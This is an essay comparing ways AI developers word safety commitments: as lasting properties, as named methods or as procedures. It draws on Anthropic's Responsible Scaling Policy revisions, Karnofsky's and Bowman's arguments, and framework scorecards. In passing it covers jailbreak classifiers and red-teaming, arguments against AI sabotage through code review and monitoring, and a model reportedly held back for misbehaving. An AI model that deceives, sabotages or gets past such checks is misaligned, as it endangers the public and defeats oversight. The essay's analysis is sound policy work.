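# Writing AI safety commitments as lasting properties or as lists of methods

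## What a safety commitment is, and what makes one an invariant

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do when it finds them. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon or automate attacks on critical computer networks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. That September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own frameworks, and four more joined them later. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

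### What the frameworks contain

Most of the twelve have the same basic parts. Nine have capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Eleven describe how the company will stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief could use them to run the model without the developer's safeguards. All twelve describe measures to keep users from using a model's dangerous abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI risks, call the link between threshold and safeguard an if-then commitment. In their example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological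 weapons, then the developer adds tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

They also point out that the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Instead, the frameworks use words such as "significantly" and "sufficiently".

Nine frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, but the conditions differ a good deal. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the promised delays depend on competitors. The company will delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if its competitors can all make that argument and its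 own precautions fall short of theirs. Otherwise it may pause or carry on. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes its recent steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company could therefore also choose to resume releases.

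The remaining common parts concern testing and governance. Seven frameworks include an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities, and nine specify when or how often the tests must happen. All twelve address accountability (who oversees the company's compliance) and how the company may update the document.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. These developers therefore have a legal duty to keep commitments they wrote themselves, so the form of those commitments matters more than it did when frameworks were voluntary.

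### Invariants in computer programs

Computer scientists have long had a method for making statements about things that keep changing. A running program alters its own data, so a statement about that data may be true now and false a microsecond later. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the method to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection between the steps of a program, "asserted to hold whenever that connection is taken". To prevent arbitrary choices of propositions, he required that if the proposition on the way into a command is true, the one on the way out must also be true. Ardis (2005), in *Invariant Assertions for Program Proofs*, recounts that Hoare then adapted the method from flowcharts to program text.

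An invariant is a statement that stays true through all of this. Write *I* for the statement, *s*₀ for the state in which the system starts, and *s* → *s*′ for a permitted step from one state to the next. Two conditions make *I* an invariant:

1. *I* is true in *s*₀.
2. If *I* is true in *s*, and *s* → *s*′ is a permitted step, then *I* is true in *s*′.

These conditions imply that *I* is true after any number of steps. Condition 1 makes it true before the first step, and if it is true after *n* steps, condition 2 makes it true after *n* + 1. Lecture slides by Weissenbacher (2024) give Floyd's phrase for this, a proof "by induction on the number of commands executed". The method is attractive because it requires examining each kind of step only once, without foreseeing which steps the program will take or in what order.

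A ledger has two accounts, one holding 70 and the other 30, and the statement is that they total 100. When a customer transfers 20 from the larger account to the smaller, the program first runs a debit command, which leaves 50 and 30, and then a credit command, which leaves 50 and 50. The total is 100 before and after the transfer but 80 between the two commands, so the statement is briefly false even though the ledger is working correctly.

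A programmer can repair this in two ways. The first is to require the statement to hold only before and after each transfer, not during one. The second is to strengthen the statement by counting money in transit, so that the debit command also records 20 as "on its way" and the sum is 50 + 30 + 20 = 100. With the first, weaker repair, an auditor who opens the ledger mid-transfer finds 20 missing and cannot tell from the total whether it is being transferred or was stolen.

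The ledger's invariant allows more than one method. A program that credits first and debits second passes through a total of 120 instead of 80 and still ends at 100. Whether the invariant holds depends on which steps are permitted. A fee of 1 that went to no account would break it, so the bank would have to forbid such fees or open an account to receive them. The invariant also protects only the total. If the program sends the 20 in the wrong direction, the accounts hold 90 and 10, which still add up to 100, but the customer has lost money.

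### From the ledger to an AI model

For an AI developer, the "state" is the model, its safeguards, and the people who have access to it. The permitted steps are routine changes such as retraining the model, giving it new tools, replacing a filter, or releasing a successor.

The analogy fails in one respect, because a programmer can work out exactly what a debit command will do to the ledger, but nobody can work out from a training run who will be able to misuse the resulting model. Condition 2 therefore has to rest on tests and argument, renewed after each change (engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case). AI policy can still borrow the precise definitions used in program verification, by stating what must be true, of which system, through which changes, and at which moments.

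The moments matter because companies attach different duties to different stages. A company trains a model, then its staff use it internally, sometimes for months, before the public gets it. OpenAI's framework, as excerpted by METR, requires safeguards against misuse before the company deploys a model at its "High" threshold, and safeguards during development for a model at its higher "Critical" threshold. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover every publicly released model. They cover an internal model only if the company judges that it could pose risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, significantly beyond those of models in an earlier report. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition. If a promise about "our models" does not mention stages, it is unclear which models it covers and when it applies.

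In the same policy, Anthropic undertakes to keep its practice in line with what its Risk Reports describe, or else to track and report noteworthy deviations. It adds that it should try hard to keep lasting changes, as distinct from temporary ones, from adding significantly to the risk. The allowance for temporary changes is sensible for maintenance, but it creates an exempted moment, like the one when the ledger totals 80. The ledger makes such exemptions look safer than they are, because its total returns to 100 when the credit arrives and nothing is lost. If a filter is off for an hour during an upgrade and someone copies out instructions for a weapon, switching the filter back on does not retrieve them, just as it would not retrieve stolen weights. A developer that exempts some moments from a promise about misuse therefore gives up more than a bank does, so the length of the exemption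 ought to be part of the promise.

### One promise in three forms

Suppose a developer has a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer guards it with a classifier, C, which is a separate machine-learning model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers as they appear and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer wants to make a public promise about this and could write any of the following.

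- As a method commitment: "We run classifier C on every request and every answer, and block whatever it flags as help with biological weapons."
- As a property commitment: "No individual or small team becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon by using our model or stealing it."
- As a procedural commitment: "Every six months we publish a report on how people could misuse our model for biological weapons, and an outside expert reviews it."

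These sentences are invented, but each closely resembles something in Anthropic's current policy, which mentions "classifier guards", a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in certain cases. The policy's version of the property sentence is qualified. It is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, that developers "make a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but declines to guarantee it against attackers who keep adapting.

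Now the developer replaces C with a new classifier, D.

Under the method commitment, the swap breaks the promise whether D is better or worse. If D is better, the developer must either keep running the worse classifier until it has revised the text, or make the swap and leave a false sentence on its website. If D is worse but cheaper to run, the same rigidity is useful, because anyone who learns of the swap can tell, without arguing about how much worse D is, that the developer has broken its word.

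The property commitment permits both swaps as long as the result still holds. It also permits the developer to drop classifiers, for instance if it has kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. If D is so weak that novices get real help, the developer breaks the commitment on the day of the swap, even if nobody notices. The obvious worry is that nobody will, because the developer can log which classifier was running on a given day but not whether small teams have become more likely to cause a catastrophe.

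The procedural commitment permits any change, as long as the developer publishes the report on time and sends it to the reviewer. The developer could install D, or switch C off and install nothing. The public gets useful information, though up to six months late, and compliance is comparatively easy to verify. The third-party review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year examines whether the company followed procedure and explicitly leaves out substantive outcomes.

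An intermediate wording is the non-regression clause, such as "We may replace classifier C, but only with something at least as strong." Anthropic's actual promise on biological and chemical weapons is of this type. Its baseline is the company's "initial Constitutional Classifiers", and the specifics can change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. Such a clause allows a better D to replace C but not a worse one, which is what most people would want from the example. However, it requires a way to rank C and D, and the ranking can depend on the attack. D might stop more of the known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) but fewer of the new ones.

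Some of the tools needed for a ranking already exist. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The company compared it with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026, which rewarded outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for the system to match or exceed all the bounty hunters combined, and the company marked the goal as completed in October. With a system like that, a developer could attack C and D with equal effort and compare the results.

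The property commitment above is not yet an invariant, because it doesn't specify a scope or the times at which it must hold. A version with both might read: "From its first internal use until we withdraw it, and whatever changes we make to the model or its safeguards, no individual or small team is significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon, by using our model or stealing it, than they would be with the tools available in 2023." The opening words cover the months of internal use. "Whatever changes we make" covers the move from C to D, including the hour when neither is running. The date sets a baseline for comparison. The word "significantly" remains, and whether any evidence could prove the commitment false depends largely on what the developer is willing to let that word mean.

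### Three ways a commitment drifts

Drift is the growing gap between a commitment and the system or world it describes. It can start in any of three places, even when nobody acts in bad faith.

The system that a commitment covers may change. Anthropic (2026), its page of policy updates, includes an October 2024 plan under which its classifiers "will be regularly updated" with data on new attacks. A commitment that named one version of such a classifier would soon be out of date. Tests can change too. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy with tasks it considered better. It later acknowledged that, on one reading, the old text had required it to amend the policy as well.

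The world may change while the system stays the same. As attackers discover new jailbreaks, an unchanged classifier protects less. The baseline in a threshold can also shift, so several companies specify a fixed one. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Anthropic measuring against the online resources of 2023.

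Pinning the baseline to a fixed year keeps a series of small increases from going uncounted. Suppose each new model makes a novice 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the best tools already available, and the developer counts anything under 20 per cent as insignificant. If the baseline is whatever is available at the time, no model crosses the line, even though the novice's chances more than double after eight models (1.1 to the eighth power is about 2.14). The second model would cross the line, at 21 per cent, if the baseline stayed at a fixed starting year. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that once rival models offer the same help, a developer can be far over the line and still add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

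Finally, the text of a commitment may change. In March 2025, METR quoted an OpenAI rule that allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. By December, METR was quoting a new version, under which OpenAI holds back a model at the "High" threshold until the risks "are sufficiently minimized". The same model, unchanged, would have faced a different test. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with the arrangement described above.

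Some kinds of safety commitment are more vulnerable to change than others. When the AI system changes, a commitment to use a particular method is the first to become false, often harmlessly. Changes in the outside world can make a commitment to maintain a property false even if the company changes nothing, and can leave a method commitment literally true but no longer very useful. A commitment to follow a procedure survives both kinds of change because it is so limited. A developer that is free to rewrite the text can still undo any of these commitments.

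A developer has three ways to write a safety commitment about a system that will have changed before most people read it. It can promise a result and leave the methods open, so that it can adopt a better safeguard as soon as it finds one. It can name the methods, because outsiders can check whether a particular classifier is running far more easily than they can check whether a result holds. Or it can do both, with a fixed promise of the result and, under it, a list of current methods that the developer may replace as long as the promise stays true.

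## The case for promising results and leaving the methods open

People who want developers to promise results argue that nobody can list the right safeguards for models that don't exist yet. The fullest evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, which committed to detailed methods in 2023, dropped many of them over the next three years, and published its reasons.

### What the first version fixed in advance

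Version 1.0 of the RSP sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic later recounted that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what models at those levels could do.

Much of the detail was about testing. The policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months, using tests chosen beforehand. Anthropic also had to devote 1 per cent of compute to elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, since a model that fails a test may only have needed a better prompt. It had to keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that it would have warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous ability. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms, so a company that triples both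 has scaled up ninefold. The policy also listed particular technical and operational safeguards for the third level.

All of these are method commitments. Version 2.0 replaced them in October 2024, and Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog.

| Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of compute for elicitation | Match the effort expected of potential adversaries | New research can make a specific method outdated |
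| A sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how further scaling and research will affect the model | The science of testing cannot yet support a precise figure |
| Tests every three months | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after initial training | Teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
| Tests chosen in advance | A positive case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best ones change too often for the board to approve each |
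| A list of safeguards for the third level | An overall standard, with requirements for meeting it | The company wants to adapt safeguards as it learns |

The elicitation rule is the clearest example of this reasoning. Suppose researchers publish a simple prompting trick that makes models much better at planning laboratory work. Under the 1 per cent rule, a developer could spend the whole sum on older techniques, overlook the trick and still comply. If the rule instead required the developer to match its adversaries, overlooking the trick would breach it, because the adversaries can read the same research.

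Anthropic described the new safeguard requirements as "more outcome-focused". Before it could offer a model for general access, the model's safeguards had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which experts attack them. Internal users and trusted customers could use a model with different safeguards, as long as the company controlled and monitored access. Anthropic still published a long list of methods on its updates page, but described it as "non-binding". The list included fake model weights as bait for thieves and four layers of defence against misuse.

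Only three of the five changes replace a method with a result. The new testing interval is still a schedule, just a longer one, and an informal estimate is a weaker version of the buffer. A sceptic will notice that Anthropic had, by its own account, missed both the old interval and the old buffer in the policy's first year. The company also conceded that it might need quantitative predictions again if capabilities start to improve less smoothly.

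A better example of failed foresight is a threshold that Anthropic downgraded in the same revision. In version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. By October 2024, the company no longer believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for them. It now treats the ability as a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. If it had followed the original commitment exactly, it would have applied its most burdensome safeguards to an ability it no longer thought required them.

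### An argument in place of a list

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, as version 3.0. In an appendix to version 3.4, which took effect in July, the company explains that it no longer lists safeguards for future models because it found that a specific list of controls "is overly rigid". It now prefers to describe what sort of argument a developer should make about the risk from its systems, and which attackers the argument should cover. It still uses the term ASL for protections already in place.

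The policy's approach to sabotage by AI systems shows the advantage most clearly. The policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. At first the argument can be simple, because the systems may not be capable of such sabotage. Once they are, the developer needs other evidence. It might show that staff review the code the models write and restrict the models' access, that it monitors the models, or that the models have no tendency to deceive. The commitment therefore stays the same while the evidence for it changes. A list of methods written early on would have consisted of capability tests, and it would have been no use once the models could pass them.

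Anthropic acknowledges a problem with this approach: developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are good enough, ideally under national regulation.

Version 3.4 is nevertheless an awkward model for anyone who wants companies to promise results, because Anthropic moved from lists to results but, in the same revision, stopped promising many of those results. The sentences about results are mostly recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Its plans for itself are much more concrete and include central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems will search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, and research projects on unconventional forms of security. Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap "nonbinding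 but publicly-declared".

### Karnofsky's argument against rigid promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has made the most detailed case for the change. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says his views are his own, not the company's.

He says the promises were meant to make companies build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to spread an understanding of the risks. He thinks none of this requires an unbreakable promise. If a company has announced that it will make its models hard to jailbreak, failure is embarrassing and annoys managers, and staff working on the problem can more easily get help from colleagues with other priorities.

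A rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its writers anticipated the situation correctly, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. Karnofsky now thinks such promises are harder to get right than he once believed.

His reasoning can be written as a bet, though he does not put it this way. Let *p* be the chance that the promise will suit the situation when it arrives, *b* the benefit if it does, and *c* the cost if it doesn't. The promise is worth making when

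*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If a bad promise does as much harm as a good one does good, a promise is worth making only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If the harm is three times the benefit, the chance must be above 75 per cent. People who agree about *p* can still disagree about the promise because they trust the company to different degrees. Someone who distrusts it will set *b* high, because the promise may be all that stops it from cutting corners, while someone who trusts it will set *b* low, because it would probably have acted well anyway. Karnofsky trusts Anthropic more than many of his critics do, and I suspect evidence about forecasting would not settle that part of the argument.

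Karnofsky expects a rigid promise that turns out to be wrong to cause several kinds of harm. One is that it diverts effort, often that of the most safety-minded employees, because they do most of the work the policy creates. In security, for example, he says the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems (weights are so large that such a limit slows a thief down). He considers the limit a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

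Another harm is that staff who find a rule unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. They may also come to resent safety rules in general, which makes the next one harder to introduce.

The harm most specific to AI is pressure on risk assessment. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to stop or slow its work if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Everyone involved therefore had a reason to find that the model had not crossed it, or that the safeguards were on schedule. Karnofsky describes this pressure as enormous, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements.

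He prefers ambitious but achievable goals and regular public reports. He saw the reports work after Anthropic published one on its third-level safeguards in May 2025. When someone proposed changing the classifiers, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The company could still make the change, but it needed a reason it was willing to publish.

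Karnofsky admits that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He doesn't think any wording can fix this, because these policies work mainly through employees who take them seriously. He hopes that outsiders will compare the reports companies publish and put pressure on those whose reports are poor.

### Rigid methods and unreachable results

Karnofsky raises two objections, which have different consequences for how to write a promise. The first is to rules that fix the wrong method, such as a testing schedule that leaves no time for good tests. A developer can address this objection by promising the result instead. The second is to promises of results that nobody knows how to achieve, and promising the result does not address that one.

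The trouble with the higher safety levels lay in the result they required, since Anthropic had specified hardly any methods for them. People at the company understood those levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it nearly as much. Anthropic makes a similar point by citing a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation, which describes its highest level of security, designed to stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible".

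Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined their purpose. Instead, it turned them into recommendations for the industry, and in doing so gave up its earlier commitment to pause on its own if necessary.

Pressure on risk assessment comes from attaching a heavy penalty to an uncertain finding. A promised result can do that as well as a promised method, and may even do it more easily. A developer that has promised no "significant" increase in risk can argue for months about what "significant" means, while one that has promised to run a certain test has little room to argue about whether it did.

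Anthropic's experience with biology shows how much room for argument there can be. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. It had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

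Those safeguards are also the best evidence that promising a result can work. The third-level standard set a demanding goal, which was to make Anthropic's models hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, and left the method open. The company developed its classifiers to comply. Karnofsky doubts that it would have become so good at preventing these jailbreaks without something like the RSP. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, and make sure that partners offering the models on their own platforms ran the same protections. All these people cooperated because they shared a public goal. Karnofsky remains unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort, and this account of success comes from the company and one of its employees.

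In this case, unlike at the higher levels, the result was within reach. That matters a great deal for invariants, because a company that reaches a roadmap goal a month late has still reached it, but an invariant that is false for a month is a broken promise. An author who takes Karnofsky seriously would write invariants only for results that the developer can already maintain, and would state more distant ambitions separately as goals. The most dangerous future models would then have the weakest promises, at least until someone works out how to make those models safe.

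### Two decisions to hold back models

Karnofsky's approach relies on people who take safety seriously, so it gains some support if companies hold back models when no rule requires it. Two companies held back models in the autumn of 2026, and no published rule is known to have forced either decision.

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Schoon (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release over misbehavior & safety concerns* that OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks and was worried that it was misbehaving.

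Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November, was partly about training. Eadicicco's report described a pause in general releases, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also mentions paused launches among the company's voluntary steps. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay about pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying he could extend it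 "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

The RSP does not appear to have required this. Its duties to delay depend on where competitors stand. One applies to a company that is clearly ahead, which hardly fits the race Amodei described, where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also added wording in April 2026 clarifying that it could pause in other circumstances.

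The decision took many staff away from other work at the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. His estimate also excludes whatever Anthropic achieves in alignment and security during the six weeks, which was the stated purpose of the delay.

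Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The company was also under public pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut that month, and that a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe AI laboratory. Investors did not punish the delay, and the shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that over its longer record the company has sometimes, but not always, accepted short-term sacrifices to do the right thing.

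The two decisions refute the claim that AI companies hold back models only when a published rule requires it. They show little about how often companies hold back without such a rule, because outsiders can't tell when a company has released a model that a more cautious one would have held back. They are also weak evidence for promising results in particular, because neither company has published the standard it found unmet. OpenAI's "bar" could be a broad judgement about the model's behaviour or a fixed list of test scores.

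OpenAI had already slowed work on its Astra model that summer, citing a published threshold. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported the slowdown on 11 August. A week later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as background a security incident involving Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had set that threshold in advance, and it affected the company's plans before anyone was certain that Astra had crossed it.

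## The case for naming the methods

A developer that promises a result usually also decides whether it has achieved that result. Supporters of naming methods see this as the main weakness of promising results, because a company under commercial pressure can often persuade itself that a risk is still acceptable. If the company had promised to keep its logs for 30 days and deleted them after ten, it would find it much harder to persuade itself that it had kept the promise.

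### What outsiders can predict and check

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company or its customers to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days. Anthropic also expected expert red-teaming to take at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic, and promised to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. An inspector with no knowledge of biology could check all three by asking for the logs, timesheets and test dates.

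Because the policy set a testing interval of three months, Anthropic could admit to missing it, and critics could repeat the admission. It is hard to see how anyone could tell whether the company had missed one of the "informal estimates" that replaced the sixfold buffer.

Companies' descriptions of their security show the same difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, compared the security measures in twelve companies' frameworks. Amazon named the encryption standard it uses (AES-256 GCM) and the certification level of the system that manages its keys. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon scored 74 per cent for its security measures and xAI scored 0. An inspector with access to Amazon's systems could soon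 find out whether the company encrypts its data as it says, but an inspector at xAI might be unable to establish whether its standards are "appropriate", because xAI didn't say how to judge that.

Outsiders also need to know what a company will do next. A regulator needs this to decide whether to step in, and a rival that might match a safeguard wants to know that the safeguard is coming. The two decisions to hold back models in the autumn of 2026 were good news for people worried about the risks, but readers of the companies' published frameworks had little way to predict them.

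Specific wording matters even more when a commitment is legally enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could more easily prove that a company deleted its logs early than that it misjudged an "acceptable" risk, which would require expert witnesses, and the company would hire its own. That difficulty gives company lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

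### Who decides what is acceptable

When Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had done so. They still make the final decision under version 3.4 of the policy, and the officer also interprets the policy. A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. OpenAI's leadership also decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

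A company could commit itself by publishing a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept, stated as the severity and likelihood of a harm. None of the twelve companies has published one in that form. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining its tolerance, with Meta highest at 22. OpenAI defines severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses) but gives no probability.

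A commitment to keep the risk of severe harm acceptably low is mostly undefined if it doesn't state a probability. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster that kills 2,000 people, the expected toll is 20 deaths. If another model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same disaster, the expected toll is 0.02 deaths. A company that has defined only the severity could release either model and tell the public that the risk of severe harm was acceptably low.

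Several companies also measure their own risk against their rivals' models, so the standard can fall without any of them deciding to lower it. Meta's threshold covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's dangerous release can put Meta's model back below the threshold. Anthropic at first rejected this kind of reasoning. In a footnote to version 1.0, it wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models did not make the same risk from its own models acceptable. In version 2.0, as GovAI recounts, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

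These objections apply most clearly to vague results, but even a precise result seems to bind a company only once the company has fixed how to measure it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent, and they found no company that had promised anything like it. Such a rate means little until the developer states who made the attempts, how skilled they were and how long they had. A developer that states these things has named a test, which is a method commitment.

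### The LeCun test

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, proposed a way to tell whether a policy depends on the goodwill of the people applying it. In *The Checklist* (2024), he asks readers to imagine that another leading developer adopts a copy of the RSP as binding policy, then puts someone in charge who thinks that fears about the safety of advanced AI are "mostly bullshit". He writes that if the policy is well written, we should still be confident that the developer will either behave safely or fail "in a very visible and accountable way". Bowman calls this the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long dismissed such fears. He compares it to a company that doesn't expect cyberattacks but follows a common security standard anyway, and probably still gets some real protection.

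An honest sceptic in charge of the policy, who follows it but sees no reason to do more than it requires, will choose the least demanding reading of every sentence that calls for judgement. So will a manager who believes in the risk but is days away from a launch.

Critics applied the test to version 2.0 soon after Anthropic released it in October 2024. The rule on access to model weights at the third safety level illustrates their concern. Version 1.0 required access to be indirect, "via managed interfaces rather than direct downloads". Version 2.0 instead called for "strong perimeters and access controls around sensitive assets", which Anthropic said it expected to combine measures such as encryption and minimal access to the weights.

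Under the older rule, the sceptic has to build the interface. If he doesn't, any engineer who can copy the weights to a laptop can show that the company is in breach. Under the newer rule, the sceptic can write a memo saying that the existing perimeters are strong. He can also skip any measure on the list, because Anthropic expected the measures but did not require them. Version 1.0 therefore does much better on the test for this requirement.

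The comparison is less one-sided for the rest of the security standard. Version 2.0 was more exact about whom the company had to keep out. It listed hacktivists, organised cybercrime groups, corporate spies and several other kinds of attacker, and it excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. A sceptic who ignored organised crime would plainly be in breach. Anthropic also had to develop plans for auditing its security, which it expected to include testing by independent experts. With an actual outside audit, the sceptic would no longer decide what counts as "strong", but a sceptic could meet the requirement as written by developing a plan.

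Much of version 1.0's security section consisted of broad themes, and Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of measures once RAND had released its report on protecting model weights. RAND released the report in May 2024, but Anthropic had not published the list by the time version 2.0 came out. Outsiders could see that the list was missing because Anthropic had promised a particular document.

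At least one critic who thought the new security standard failed the test later withdrew the objection. The critic decided that nobody knew which security measures would matter most, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste resources, and that it would do better to promise a process and let outsiders audit it. Karnofsky's argument against rigid promises starts from the same uncertainty.

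Bowman warned that a policy that is too vague earns less trust and sets a poor example for other companies, but also that one that is too detailed too early commits the company to "needless costly busywork". He did not present his test as an argument for long lists either. For the fourth safety level, he expected Anthropic to set high-level criteria for a safety case, because it could not say in advance which tests a model would have to pass. There are two ways to pass his test, and named methods help most with the second. A sceptic can install every safeguard on a list and still run an unsafe company, but skipping one would leave evidence.

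### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how much the frameworks leave open. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and published their reasoning for each score. They drew the criteria from a model of risk management based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

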